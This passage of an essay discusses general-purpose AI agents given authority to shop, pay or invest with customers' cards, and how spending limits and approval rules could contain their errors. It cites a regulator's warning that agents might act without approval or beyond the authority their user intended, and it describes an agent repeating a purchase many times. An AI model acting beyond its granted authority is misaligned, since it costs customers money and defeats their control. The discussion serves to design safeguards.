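Financial firms have long used software that lends or trades by itself, but they are now giving similar authority to general-purpose AI agents. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced services that let an agent shop and pay with a customer's card, within limits the customer sets. In September, Google announced a payment protocol under which the customer either approves the final purchase or signs instructions in advance, such as a maximum price. In December, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned that agents might act without a person's approval or go beyond the authority their user intended.

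These announcements describe what an agent may do but give no evidence of how often it makes mistakes. An agent shopping for a customer is slower than Knight's router but can fail in the same way, by repeating an action that is harmless once. A limit of $100 per purchase would still allow 50 purchases of $99, whereas a limit of $200 a day would stop the agent after two each day, so the customer would know in advance the most she could lose before she next checks her account.

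A customer who had to approve every purchase by an AI agent would probably become complacent, so the agent should ask her only about payments that are large, unusual or hard to reverse. It could delay a first transfer to an unknown recipient by a day but buy a refundable train ticket at once. An agent that borrows or invests on her behalf needs tighter limits than one that only shops, because a loan can cost her more than she has in the account.
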